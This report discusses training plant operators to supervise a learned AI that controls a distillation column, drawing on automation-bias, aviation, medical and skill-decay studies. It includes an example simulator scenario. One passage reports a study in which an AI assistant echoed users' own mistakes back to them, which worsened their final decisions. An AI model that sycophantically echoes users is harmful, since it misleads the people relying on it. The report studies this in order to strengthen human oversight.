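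Operators of a very reliable AI probably face a harder version of this problem. Suppose the share of the column AI's requests that are wrong rises from 2 to 4 percent. In 100 requests, which take about 17 shifts, the average number of errors rises from two to four. But an AI that had not changed would still make four or more errors in about one of every seven batches of 100 by chance. Training therefore cannot enable an operator to detect such a change reliably from experience. The engineers have to count the errors across all crews and tell operators what they find.

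How people check an aid also depends on the type of error it tends to make. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) had 68 people monitor simulated drones with an aid that warned of collisions. Some versions of the aid tended to miss collisions and others to give false alarms, and the researchers made the two errors equally noticeable. People were more likely to act on a warning if the aid tended to miss collisions. They were more likely to accept that no warning meant no collision if it tended to give false alarms, which makes sense because an aid that warns too often probably misses few collisions. But trust fell by a similar amount with both kinds of error, so a single trust score would not show whether people had stopped checking the aid's warnings or stopped checking for collisions it missed.

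A plant should tell operators what share of the AI's requests were wrong and what share of disturbances the AI missed. If the AI's requests are often wrong but it misses few disturbances, operators should focus on judging its requests.

Training that only makes people suspicious would create a different problem, because they would ignore good advice. *Leaving money on the table* (Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) compared 127 people's use of a diagnostic aid with the best possible strategy. People performed below that standard throughout, and fell furthest short when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when its advice could have helped them most. A course that stages failure after failure could encourage people to ignore good advice, particularly if they assume the real aid fails as often as the one in the exercises. In Bahner's training, the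 aid missed two faults out of ten, a rate that would be far too high in a working plant.

### Do professionals do better?

Jamieson and Skraaning object that research on levels of automation relies on students with a few hours of training, who are not professional operators. The same objection applies to the Berlin experiments. Studies of professionals suggest that expertise reduces the problem but does not remove it.

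The closest evidence from aviation is a 2001 simulator study of in-flight icing by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder, which Manzey and colleagues describe. Pilots with an aid made more correct decisions than pilots without one when its information was right, but did worse when it was wrong. This was mainly because they followed the aid even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The harm was greater when the aid recommended an action than when it only identified the type of icing.

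*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
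|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still got fewer than half of those cases right. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with 20 radiology residents, the more senior residents were also much less likely to be swayed by the AI. Experience seems to help less in teaching. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) asked tutors and members of the public to judge tutoring decisions with help from an AI. When the AI's label was wrong and had no explanation, the tutors were wrong 66.0 percent of the time and the members of the public 75.5 percent.

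General teaching about AI doesn't seem to be enough either. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT. The researchers inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions for one group, which scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the group given error-free suggestions. Because the researchers wrote the errors, the result doesn't depend on how good the model was. Both groups had taken the course, so the trial shows that physicians were still vulnerable after taking it, but not whether it helped.

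These professionals judged separate cases, whereas a plant operator watches one process continuously and can see whether the last decision worked, which should make some errors easier to catch. But the operator also works with the same AI for years, while the Berlin sessions lasted a few hours. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory has to compress effects that normally develop over months. Bahner's students also clicked on a reading every three or four seconds when nothing was wrong, and nobody could keep that up for a 12-hour shift. A plant should therefore treat the lasting effect of a single staged failure as unproven and repeat the exercise.

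### Do the results apply to learned models?

The Berlin aid was conventional software that dealt with a small, fixed set of faults. The 2012 version of the simulator had nine possible malfunctions, each with its own symptoms, and a false diagnosis always clearly contradicted the readings. A learned model is more likely to go wrong in unusual conditions, when the readings may be ambiguous and the operator is unsure too. Operators will probably find such errors harder to catch than the students did, even after good training. René van Paassen of Delft University of Technology and a co-author argued in 2024 that simulator training with automation and equipment failures remains necessary when AI enters the workplace. This is an expert judgement, and it leaves open how well such training will work.

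The advice of assistants based on language models can depend on what the user has just told them, a problem the Berlin aid did not have. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) studied people who ranked items for a survival scenario, consulted an AI assistant and then gave a final ranking. Better initial rankings led to better advice. The assistant also repeated some of the users' mistakes, and the more it repeated, the worse their final rankings were. An operator who wrongly suspects a fouled condenser and types "I think the condenser is fouled, do you agree?" may therefore get the same mistake back in more confident words. Operators should form their own view first, as the routine requires, but not include it in their question to the assistant. Asking "What could explain rising pressure with normal cooling-water flow?" is more likely to produce an independent answer.

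Trainers cannot stage every error a learned model might make. But the Berlin students' learning was specific to the function that failed, such as the alarm or the diagnosis, and operators can practise handling failures of those functions without knowing every cause. A bad steam request could come from an unfamiliar feed, a poor reward or a recent update, but in each case the operator sees a request that does not fit the temperatures. Sorting failures by what the operator sees therefore gives a list short enough to train for. This assumes that practice with one cause helps with others, which the plant can test by reserving some causes for the final exercises.

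For the column, the list might look like this:

| What the operator sees | Staged event | What reveals the truth | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | The feed changes, the AI does nothing, and the backup alarm has failed | The bottom temperature drops below its expected value | When the drop first became visible, and when the trainee reacted |
| A request in the wrong direction | The AI asks to cut steam while the column is cooling | The temperature trend | The same event with the request approved and rejected |
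| A request that is too large | The AI asks for a 3 percent cut when 1 percent is enough | The bottom is only slightly warmer than expected | The temperature after each size of cut |
| A request based on a false reading | One lower thermometer sticks | The other lower thermometer and a third measurement | Which instrument was wrong, and how the trainee could have told |
| An unnecessary warning | The AI briefly uses more cooling water, then stops | All fans are running and the cooling-water temperature is steady | What an unneeded intervention would have cost |
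| A good request that looks wrong | The AI asks for an unusually large cut that the column needs | The bottom is well above its expected temperature | The steam that a rejection would have wasted |

Instructors can start with one kind of failure at a time and make about one event in five a failure, as in Bahner's training, so that trainees get enough practice. Later sessions should mix the kinds of failure without announcing them. The last sessions should use roughly the failure rate operators will meet at work, and the instructor should tell trainees that the earlier rate was artificially high. If 2 percent of requests are bad, a session of 50 will contain no bad ones about 36 percent of the time (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). The instructor should tell a trainee who checks and approves all 50 requests in such a session that they did the job correctly.

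## Practising unexpected events in simulators

Trainees will soon come to expect the six staged events in the column's training list. Once they have met each one a few times, they can pass a session by working out which one the instructor has chosen, but the next fault in the plant may not resemble any of the six.

When an instructor announces "engine failure after take-off", the trainee practises the response but doesn't practise noticing that something is wrong, working out what it is, or choosing between possible responses. Running events in a fixed order has the same effect, though less obviously, because trainees learn when to expect the failure, such as after the second radio call.

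A longer list doesn't solve this. A unit with 20 parts that can fail has 190 possible pairs of failures, not counting the AI's errors. *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* (Hancock, Cruit and colleagues, 2022), a review funded by the FAA, argues that advanced aircraft now have too many possible states for "if this, then that" checklists to cover. Rehearsal is still worthwhile for responses that have to be fast and are always the same, but it isn't enough on its own.

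### Familiar emergencies in unfamiliar forms

In 2013 the NASA psychologist Steve Casner and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams published a test of how far pilots' rehearsed responses carry over to unfamiliar situations. They put 18 working Boeing 747 pilots, nine captains and nine first officers, in a realistic 747 simulator. The pilots faced three events that airlines train for: a stall, an engine failure on take-off, and wind shear (a sudden change of wind) close to the ground. The researchers presented these events both as training normally does and in circumstances the pilots had not practised.

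All 18 pilots responded correctly to the familiar versions, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. They often struggled or made critical errors with the unfamiliar versions, and some did not recognise the event at all. Geven's explanation was that people have to learn to recognise an emergency in its different forms, which standard drills do not teach.

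Kinney's master's thesis, *Physiological Arousal, Information Processing, Performance and Expertise in Expected and Unexpected Abnormal Flight Events* (2018), criticises the method. The researchers had told the pilots that their personal skill was not being assessed, which may have made them try less hard. The second pilot was working for the researchers and acted only when asked, whereas a real colleague would have spoken up. The first problem probably matters little, since it applied to the familiar versions too. The passive colleague matters more, because a second opinion helps most when nobody knows what is happening. The experiment may therefore exaggerate how badly a full crew would do.

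Kinney ran a similar comparison with general aviation pilots in a simulator that did not move. They too performed worse when an engine failure or stall was unexpected. After the engine failure, their hearts beat faster and their attention narrowed to fewer instruments. Their eye movements during the stall suggested that they had not recognised it. But the pilots who were most aroused did not perform worst, so teaching people to stay calm would probably not have been enough.

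### Practice that varies

If predictable practice produces narrow skills, making it less predictable should broaden them. Annemarie Landman and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in 2018 and included as a chapter in Landman's *Managing Startle and Surprise in the Cockpit* (2019). Twenty airline pilots, in two groups of ten, flew a simulated twin-propeller light aircraft, a type few of them knew well. Each pilot practised 14 short runs: six take-offs with an engine failure, four low passes over a runway with a rudder failure, and four low passes with an engine failure.

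The control group practised one kind of run at a time, with little variation, and heard beforehand what would fail and how to respond. The second group practised different kinds of runs in a mixed order, and the wind, the timing of the failure and the side on which an engine failed also varied. These pilots heard only that something would go wrong, and got an explanation after the first run of each pair. Both groups flew for about 30 minutes, and the second group generally took longer to identify the failures.

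The transfer test combined the failures in a new way at a different airport. One engine gradually lost power during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Below about 80 knots, the remaining controls could not hold the aircraft straight against the uneven thrust. Pilots therefore had to land fast or use very little power, and nobody had taught them either solution.

Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten in the control group. Four pilots in the control group lost control in the air, and three of them responded by adding power, which made it worse.

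This is a large difference for half an hour of practice, but it has limits:

- The test came straight after the practice, so it can't show how long the benefit lasts.
- The varied group got less information, more variation and a mixed order all at once, and nobody can tell which of these helped. They also had to change speed during the low passes, which may have taught them directly how speed affects control.
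- In another test, the airspeed display slowly went wrong, a fault neither group had practised. The groups did about equally well.

The most important result for a training programme is that varied practice gave pilots a better understanding of uneven thrust, but there was no sign that it made them better at handling surprises in general. A plant therefore has to decide which principles its operators need, such as the column's heat balance, and vary the situations in which they practise each one.

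### Startle and surprise

*Startle* is a rapid reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a bang or a flash. The muscles tense, the heart speeds up, and the person briefly stops what they were doing. *Surprise* comes from a mismatch between what someone expected and what they observe. Something that fails to happen can cause it, such as an expected increase in thrust. Either reaction can occur largely without the other, as when a thunderclap in a forecast storm startles a pilot or a falling temperature surprises an operator.

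Startle and surprise also last for different lengths of time. EASA's *Startle Effect Management* (2018), a study by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre with the airline KLM, puts the startle reflex at no more than about 1.5 seconds. Startle can interrupt simple tasks for up to three seconds and more complex movements for up to ten. Thinking can take longer to recover. In older experiments that Kinney reviews, a loud bang impaired mental tasks for around 17 to 31 seconds. Surprise lasts until the person finds an explanation that fits, which may take minutes.

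Startle pulls attention towards whatever caused it and leaves less capacity for reasoning. Surprise sets off a search for a new explanation, which Landman calls *reframing*. Landman argues that stress makes reframing harder by fixing attention on the most noticeable signals and filling working memory. Operators may then keep trying to fit new readings to their old explanation, as the Three Mile Island operators did.

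Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, tried to measure the effects of startle and surprise separately. Twenty-six pilots flew eight scenarios while classifying spoken numbers as odd or even. Their answers came 49 milliseconds later for each extra point on a five-point startle scale, while surprise had no significant separate effect. But an engine failure slowed the answers by about 257 milliseconds compared with a normal take-off, even after the researchers allowed for startle and surprise ratings, so the work of controlling the aircraft seems to have mattered more than startle. Classifying numbers is also a poor measure of whether a pilot has understood a fault, which is what surprise should impair.

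For the column, a startle that delayed the operator by 30 seconds would use up about 7 percent of the seven minutes available, but a wrong explanation could use up all of them. The plant should therefore spend most of its simulator time on surprise, as EASA's study recommends for pilots.

#### Techniques for the first moments

Some airlines teach pilots a short routine for regaining control of their thinking. In a KLM trial, 40 pilots learned to relax, observe and confirm, and they collected information more effectively after an unexpected event. Classroom teaching plus simulator coaching worked better than classroom teaching alone.

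Landman's results with two other routines are mixed. Twelve pilots learned a checklist with four steps: calm down, call out the basic readings, outline the problem, and make a plan. They planned better than 12 pilots without the checklist, but their immediate responses were worse because they tended to start the checklist too early. An airline tried a simpler routine in which pilots slowly turned their heads from the side window across the instruments to their colleague. Very few used it in the simulator session that followed.

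So trainees need to practise deciding when to start the routine, as well as the routine itself. At the column, that means first rejecting a doubtful request, because this does no immediate harm, and then pausing to look at the temperatures.

### Training programmes in airlines and plants

Airlines used to test crews on much the same manoeuvres at each simulator visit. *Evidence-based training*, for which the International Civil Aviation Organization published a manual in 2013, replaces much of that repetition. Accident reports, flight data and training records determine the topics. Instructors assess eight competencies, including situation awareness, workload management, and control of the flight path both with and without automation. A session usually starts with a realistic flight that shows where a crew is weak. The crew then practises particular manoeuvres and flies scenarios that develop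 the weaker competencies.

Evidence-based training draws mostly on evidence about what to train, which doesn't prove that a given session works. Past flight data also can't reveal the errors of an AI that has not yet been used in flight. Crews tell each other about the scenarios, so each one stops being a surprise soon after the first few crews have flown it, and an airline needs several versions.

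Process plants use *operator training simulators*. A mathematical model calculates flows, temperatures and pressures, and the trainee sees them on copies of the control room screens. The instructor can make a pump fail, falsify a reading, freeze the process or rerun it from a saved point. Many plants buy a simulator before they start a new unit, so that the crew can practise start-up without risking damage to the real equipment. In 2005, a column overfilled during a start-up at BP's Texas City refinery, and the resulting explosion killed 15 people. The US Chemical Safety Board then recommended training operators for abnormal situations with simulators or similar tools.

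Plant simulators are better than airline simulators for practising unusual faults, because an instructor can alter almost any part of the process. Airlines are generally better at assessing how a crew works. A plant could use the airlines' competencies to assess its crews and keep its own simulator.

### What the simulator has to reproduce

*Fidelity* is how closely a simulator matches the real job. A more expensive simulator may not be more faithful in the respect that matters. In 2019 Boeing corrected the software of its 737 MAX simulators. The New York Times reported that the software had not reproduced how hard the manual trim wheel can be to turn at high speed. The Ethiopian Airlines crew had met this same difficulty.

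Landman's simulator combined the displays of a jet with the behaviour of a small propeller aircraft. It did not match any real aircraft, but it correctly reproduced the relationship between speed, thrust and control, which the pilots had to learn.

| Task | What has to match the real job | Cheapest simulator likely to be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the AI's requests | The screen, the AI's requests, and readings that change at normal speed | A desktop computer that replays plant records |
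| Finding a false reading | How the instruments normally relate to one another, including noise and delays | A process model on a desktop computer |
| Controlling the steam by hand | The size and delay of the column's response, and how the controllers behave | A process model with a copy of the control software |
| Taking over in an upset | All of the above, the full set of alarms, and the AI's reactions to the operator | A full operator training simulator |
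| Flying an aircraft by hand near its limits | Control forces, and the aircraft's response outside normal flight | A full flight simulator whose model is valid in those conditions |

The alarms belong on this list because the Air France 447 pilots had practised without them.

A plant can check a cheap desktop simulator by giving experienced operators the same task on it and on a full-scale simulator. The desktop simulator is probably good enough for that task if operators use the same readings and reach the same decisions in about the same time on both, but not if they do well on it because it shows only one page.

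### Simulating a learned AI

A programmer can copy the rules of conventional automation into the simulator, but a learned model has no such rules. A simple stand-in for the model will make whatever mistakes its programmer thought of, so trainees would become good at catching those mistakes, which may differ from the real model's.

The best solution is to run the same version of the model that the plant uses, with the same input processing, limits and confidence warnings, on a computer that can't send commands to the plant. The buyer should require this in the contract, because a supplier may be reluctant to hand over a copy later.

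Even the real model can mislead trainees if it learned on the same simulator they are using. The Yokkaichi AI, like many such systems, was trained on a simulator before it controlled the tower. Wherever the simulator differs from the plant, the AI has learned the simulator's behaviour and will perform badly in the plant, but the simulator cannot reveal these errors. Engineers can expose some of them by changing the process model, for instance by making the column respond 20 percent more slowly, or by feeding the AI real plant records.

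Sometimes the only option is a second model that imitates the real AI. Its overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well it reproduces the real AI's errors. If 2 percent of the real AI's requests are wrong, an imitation could match the other 98 percent and reproduce none of the errors. Engineers should instead take, say, 200 known bad requests and count how many the imitation also gets wrong, in the same direction and by about the same amount. They also have to check that it doesn't add errors of its own.

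Recordings of the AI cost even less. They are suitable for practising a single decision, such as whether to approve a steam cut, but not a takeover, because the recorded AI doesn't respond to the trainee's actions. When an instructor needs an error at a particular moment, software can replace the AI's real request with a bad one from the records.

### Where scenarios come from

The plant's own logs are the best place to start looking for errors to practise on. Rejected requests are easy to find, but they include only the errors that somebody caught. A better source is approved requests after which the bottom temperature differed from the AI's prediction by more than, say, 1 degree. Some of these will be errors that nobody noticed, which operators most need to practise catching.

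Near-miss reports can also show what the operator was thinking. Operators should record what they saw, in what order, and what they believed at the time, preferably before anyone tells them the cause. Trainers can then build a scenario that presents those cues without revealing the cause. The scenario should begin well before the fault so that the first cue doesn't stand out too much.

Logs contain few conditions outside the operating domain, so engineers have to create them. They might run the AI against the process model with every combination of five feed compositions, five outdoor temperatures and four feed rates, some of them beyond the tested limits. The 100 runs would include the unusual feed on a cold day. Engineers can turn a run into a training scenario if the AI errs and an operator could notice in time. They have to address any error that no operator could notice in time themselves,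 because training can't fix it. The course should also include a few runs in which the AI copes well outside its domain, or trainees will learn that an "outside domain" warning always means the AI's request is wrong.

Someone who knows the process should check each scenario for physically impossible behaviour. Experienced operators quickly notice when a simulated column behaves in a way no real column would, and they stop taking the session seriously.

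### A complete scenario for the column

This scenario is for trainees who have already practised bad steam requests and stuck thermometers. It uses the same principle, the column's heat balance, but the cause of the fault is new to them. The instructor asks the trainee to run the column for an hour and does not mention a fault. The column runs normally for the first 30 minutes. Near the end of this period, the AI makes a correct 1 percent steam adjustment, so it needs approval for any further change.

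#### The hidden fault

The steam flow meter starts to read 6 percent too high. The flow controller closes the valve to bring the reading back to its setpoint, so the column gets about 6 percent less steam than the screen shows. At the same moment, a change of tank brings in warmer feed, which needs about 3 percent less steam. The column therefore gets about 3 percent less steam than it needs.

The AI relies on the false reading and requests a cut in steam because the feed is warmer. The feed is indeed warmer, but the cut would double the shortage. The engineers have run this fault with the plant's actual model and confirmed that the model makes this request.

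#### Cues and expected actions

| Minute | Cue | Expected action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The steam valve moves from 50 to 47 percent open; the measured flow stays at its setpoint | None yet, though an alert trainee may mention it |
| 1 | The bottom is at 117.7°C and falling; the AI asks for a 3 percent steam cut because the feed is warmer | Check the temperatures and reject the request by minute 3 |
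| 2 | The backup alarm sounds: temperature falling, steam not increased | Say that the column needs more heat |
| 3 | A colleague phones about a pump on another unit | Say that the column is upset, and call back later |
| 4 | The bottom is at 116.8°C; all three thermometers are falling | Rule out a false temperature; raise the steam setpoint by at least 3 percent by minute 6 |
| 6 to 11 | The temperature levels off and starts to recover | Judge the correction by the temperature, not the steam flow reading |
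| After 11 | The column is steady, with the valve too far closed for the flow shown | Identify the flow meter and report it |

A correction that starts at minute 6 takes effect by minute 11, one minute before the trip.

#### Pass criteria

- The trainee rejects the request by minute 3 and gives the falling temperature as the reason.
- The trainee starts raising the steam by minute 6 or, failing that, puts the column into its holding state by minute 7. The column does not trip.
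- By minute 15, the trainee names the flow meter as the likely fault and points to the valve position or another independent sign.
- The trainee tells the shift supervisor that the steam is under manual control, and keeps it there until a technician has checked the meter.

A trainee who uses the holding state has kept the plant safe, but has to repeat the diagnosis in another version of the exercise. Switching off the AI is not enough to pass, because the steam stays too low.

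In one alternative version, the meter reads too low, so the column overheats and the AI is right to make a cut but makes it too small. In another, the meter works and the request is good.

#### Debrief questions

The instructor asks the first four questions before revealing the fault, then replays the session with the true steam flow on the screen.

1. What did you expect the column to do when the feed changed?
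2. Which reading was the first that didn't fit, and when did you notice it?
3. What did you think was wrong at minute 2, and what changed your mind, if anything did?
4. The AI's reason was true. Why was its request still wrong?
5. Why did the steam flow look normal?
6. At what point would you have stopped looking for the cause and put the column into its holding state?
7. Where else on this unit could one false reading mislead both the AI and an ordinary controller?

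## Keeping manual and diagnostic skills

An operator who spots a false flow meter reading in a March exercise may miss one in September, because months can pass at work without a similar fault. The plant therefore has to repeat its exercises, at intervals that depend on the skill.

### Which skills fade, and how fast

Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained two groups to fly an aircraft simulator, gave one group twice as much training as the other, and tested both after four months without practice. The trainees could still hold the aircraft on its path almost as well as before, and any decline was too small to matter in real flying. They did much worse at procedures, which require a pilot to carry out separate steps in order.

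Later researchers distinguished hand-eye skills, such as scanning instruments and moving the controls, from cognitive skills, such as remembering the next step, working out where the aircraft is and recognising that something is abnormal. US rules make a similar distinction. A pilot without passengers can go almost two years without flying and still legally fly by looking outside, but the limit for flying on instruments is six months.

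Hand-eye skills also fade. The research organisation MITRE (2021) describes an experiment in which 465 students practised a tracking task for either one hour or eight. The longer training helped at first but made no difference after two years.

*Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* (2022), a review of 58 studies, found that skills fade fastest when a task has many steps with a fixed order and timing, like starting up or shutting down a unit. They last longer when the task is continuous or people understand how its parts fit together. But in one study, the skill that faded most was a simple, standardised one that the operators had the most experience with, and it faded despite refresher practice.

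In medicine, skill at emergency airway care and defibrillation declines four to six months after training, and skill at keyhole surgery after six to eight months, according to *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*. Skill at inserting dialysis catheters lasts at least a year. Most studies of skill decline tested novices or recent graduates, so experienced staff may keep their skills longer.

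Plant managers should not assume that operators' skill at controlling a column by hand will last as long without practice as a pilot's skill at handling the controls, because controlling a column is mostly reasoning. The operator types a steam setpoint, waits several minutes, and decides whether to type another.

### Airline pilots without their automation

Steve Casner and three colleagues (2014) tested what airline pilots can still do after years of using automation. Sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots, averaging nearly 18,000 flying hours, flew into Memphis in a full simulator. Most of them did not know the airport. The second pilot worked for the researchers and carried out requests without offering advice.

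The 16 pilots flew with three levels of automation: on autopilot, by hand following the flight director's bars, and by hand on raw instruments with no flight director. Only two said they ever practised on raw instruments at work.

The pilots still handled the aircraft fairly well. On the arrival, they strayed more than 10 knots from 8 percent of their assigned speeds on autopilot, 23 percent with the flight director and 15 percent on raw instruments, but these differences were not statistically significant. They made few errors on the approach but did worse on the missed approach, in which a pilot abandons a landing and climbs away. They missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds during that phase in one of the two manual conditions and two of 32 in the other. The higher figure is for raw instruments in the paper's table but for the flight director in its text.

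The pilots then navigated by radio beacon instead of by flight computer, which none of them practised at work. They could still operate the equipment. Their trouble was in keeping track of where they were and what came next:

| Navigation task | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Tune the beacon | 6% |
| Fly to the beacon | 6% |
| Hold assigned speeds | 0% |
| Keep to assigned altitudes | 16% |
| Respect the minimum altitude for the approach | 19% |
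| Set the final approach course | 25% |
| Fly the correct heading after the missed approach | 38% |
| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 44% |

Only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without any of these errors.

For the last test, the researchers turned off the system that warns of instrument failures and made three instruments malfunction. In the airspeed failure, every speed reading in the cockpit was wrong.

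| Failure | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator was off | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
| All airspeeds were false | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning |

Nearly all the pilots noticed each problem, but many were slow to work out what it was. Half of them set off the stall warning at least four times. Pilots who said they practised handling puzzling readings in their regular training did no better, perhaps because that training repeats a few familiar failures.

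In a study by Casner and colleagues, an experimenter asked pilots what they were thinking about roughly every two minutes during normal flight. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20.0 percent of the time on autopilot, 11.7 percent with manual control and 6.9 percent on raw instruments. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56, where 1 is the maximum) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). The researchers suggest that whether pilots keep their cognitive skills depends on how closely they follow the flight while the automation flies it.

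This is plausible, but the study compared conditions on one occasion and did not track skills over years, so the attentive pilots may always have been better navigators. Skill fade is still the most likely explanation, because all 16 said they had once been thoroughly trained in beacon navigation, although nobody had measured their skill at the time. An FAA project did retest a separate group 8, 16 and 24 months after they qualified, but these were inexperienced private pilots, not airline crews supervising automation.

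### Endoscopists after AI arrived

A more direct test comes from medicine, where doctors sometimes work with an AI and sometimes without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors examine the bowel with a camera. From late 2021, an AI marked possible growths on the screen on some days and was off on others.

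The researchers looked only at examinations done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of these examinations (226 of 795) in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4 percent (145 of 648) in the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 examinations each. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small or very large.

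The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose by about three-quarters. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The study did not record how long they spent inspecting each bowel, an omission that Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers important. Zhou also thinks the two groups of patients probably still differed after the statistical adjustments.

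The results with the AI switched on support that suspicion. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, a lower rate than before the AI was introduced. Either the doctors lost more skill than the AI made up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas.

A Norwegian follow-up found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

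| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse after the AI than before it. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest change.

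The Norwegian doctors were tested after they had stopped using the AI, while the Polish doctors still used it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also never have relied much on the AI, since it did not improve their results. The Polish arrangement is closer to that of a control room, where operators have to take over from an AI they use every day.

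A third, longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025), found no decline in unassisted detection over three years at one centre. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomed the result but noted that developers of the AI were on the study team. A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), pointed out that in the same data doctors found fewer large adenomas and cancers with the AI than without it. An overall detection rate can hide poor performance on the cases that matter most, so a plant should score operators on dangerous faults separately from common ones.

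### Evidence from process plants

Nothing equivalent seems to exist for process plants. Researchers there have mostly studied how to preserve rarely used skills, not what happens to working operators when an AI takes over part of their job.

The most useful experiments are by Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?* They taught 240 engineering students to start up a simulated waste-water plant, which includes a column. The procedure had at least 13 steps. A week later, a quarter of the students practised it again with the manual, a quarter took a test in which they had one attempt without help, and a quarter rehearsed it mentally with exercises such as putting the steps in order. The rest did nothing. In the third week, everyone started up the plant without help. The table shows their mistakes as a share of the maximum possible:

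| Start-up task | No refresher | Mental rehearsal | Skill test | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in a fixed order | 53% | 42% | 39% | 26% |
| Later steps depend on a temperature | 67% | 60% | 60% | 35% |
| Two sequences at once | 64% | 43% | 48% | 35% |

In the fixed-order task, students without a refresher produced an average of 337 litres of purified gas in their best attempt on the first day, and 83 litres two weeks later. Part of that drop comes from comparing the best of four attempts with a single one. The practice group had the lowest error rate in all three tasks, though not every difference was statistically significant. It ran the procedure four times and the test group only once, so the amount of practice may matter more than the method. Students who learned a procedure in two hours will forget it sooner than operators who have used it for years.

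Two small field studies tested refresher training in conditions closer to real work. Vogel, Conein and colleagues (2025), in *What should I do now?*, gave a virtual reality refresher to 24 trainee chemical technicians, who then made fewer errors in emergency scenarios and responded faster. A second refresher, for 45 people, covered teamwork and took place on the job. Vogel and colleagues note that the chemical industry has no standard for refresher training comparable to those in aviation and shipping.

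### Aviation's rules on manual flying

The FAA has been trying to get airline pilots to fly by hand more often. Informa Markets' *If pilots focus on flight path management instead of on automation…* traces the effort to a 2013 safety alert, which the agency updated in 2017. A joint FAA-industry working group put manual flying first among its 18 recommendations. According to *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, the group wanted training and checks to cover manual flying directly, pilots to have opportunities to practise it, and airline policies to support it.

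The FAA's current guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), treats manual flying, monitoring, managing automation and controlling the aircraft's energy as parts of one job. It is an advisory circular, so airlines are not bound by it, but separate US regulations require airline pilots to practise certain manoeuvres by hand in a simulator, including slow flight, flight without reliable airspeed, and an instrument departure and arrival.

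Judging a plant's shifts by how many hours the AI was on would discourage operators from switching it off for practice, just as Asiana's preference for automation discouraged its pilots from flying manually.

Casner's results also suggest that practising hand flying is not enough, because it exercises the skills that last best. The pilots had the most trouble with navigation and faulty instruments, and they could practise dealing with both without touching the controls.

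### Comparing the remedies

Bainbridge suggested scheduled manual operation, which maintains an operator's feel for how much and how soon to correct the real column. But operators will do it only in calm conditions, so it gives them little practice at diagnosis. It also loses much of its value if the AI's recommendation stays on the screen. Casner and colleagues thought that following the flight director by hand probably fails to keep pilots' instrument scanning sharp, since the bars show which control inputs to make. The column's screen should therefore hide the AI's recommendations during manual practice.

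**Simulator refreshers** have the best experimental support and are the only safe way to practise serious faults. The 2022 review found that even minor refreshers slowed skill loss, though none stopped it completely. It also found that people who taught a complex task to others remembered more of it themselves, so a plant can ask experienced operators to help run the sessions.

**Judging before seeing the AI's answer** gives operators far more frequent practice. If 16 operators share the column's console and the AI makes six requests per shift, each operator would make about 270 judgements a year. But nobody has shown that this practice preserves skills, and Budzyń and colleagues mention it only as a topic for future studies. Operators also get no practice at taking over, and they judge only the situations in which the AI makes a request.

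**Job rotation** spreads experience when some units use AI and others don't. One chemical plant operator, quoted in the 2022 review, wanted managers to plan staffing so that "everyone does everything regularly so that the knowledge doesn't get lost". But rotation can also create long gaps in practice. An operator who moves every month among four units is away from each for three months at a time, nearly as long as the gap in the 1971 experiment. Changing team members may itself be useful, since the review describes a study in which teams with new members coordinated better after a break.

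These remedies cover different skills, so most plants will need a combination. None replaces initial training for operators who have never controlled the column by hand.

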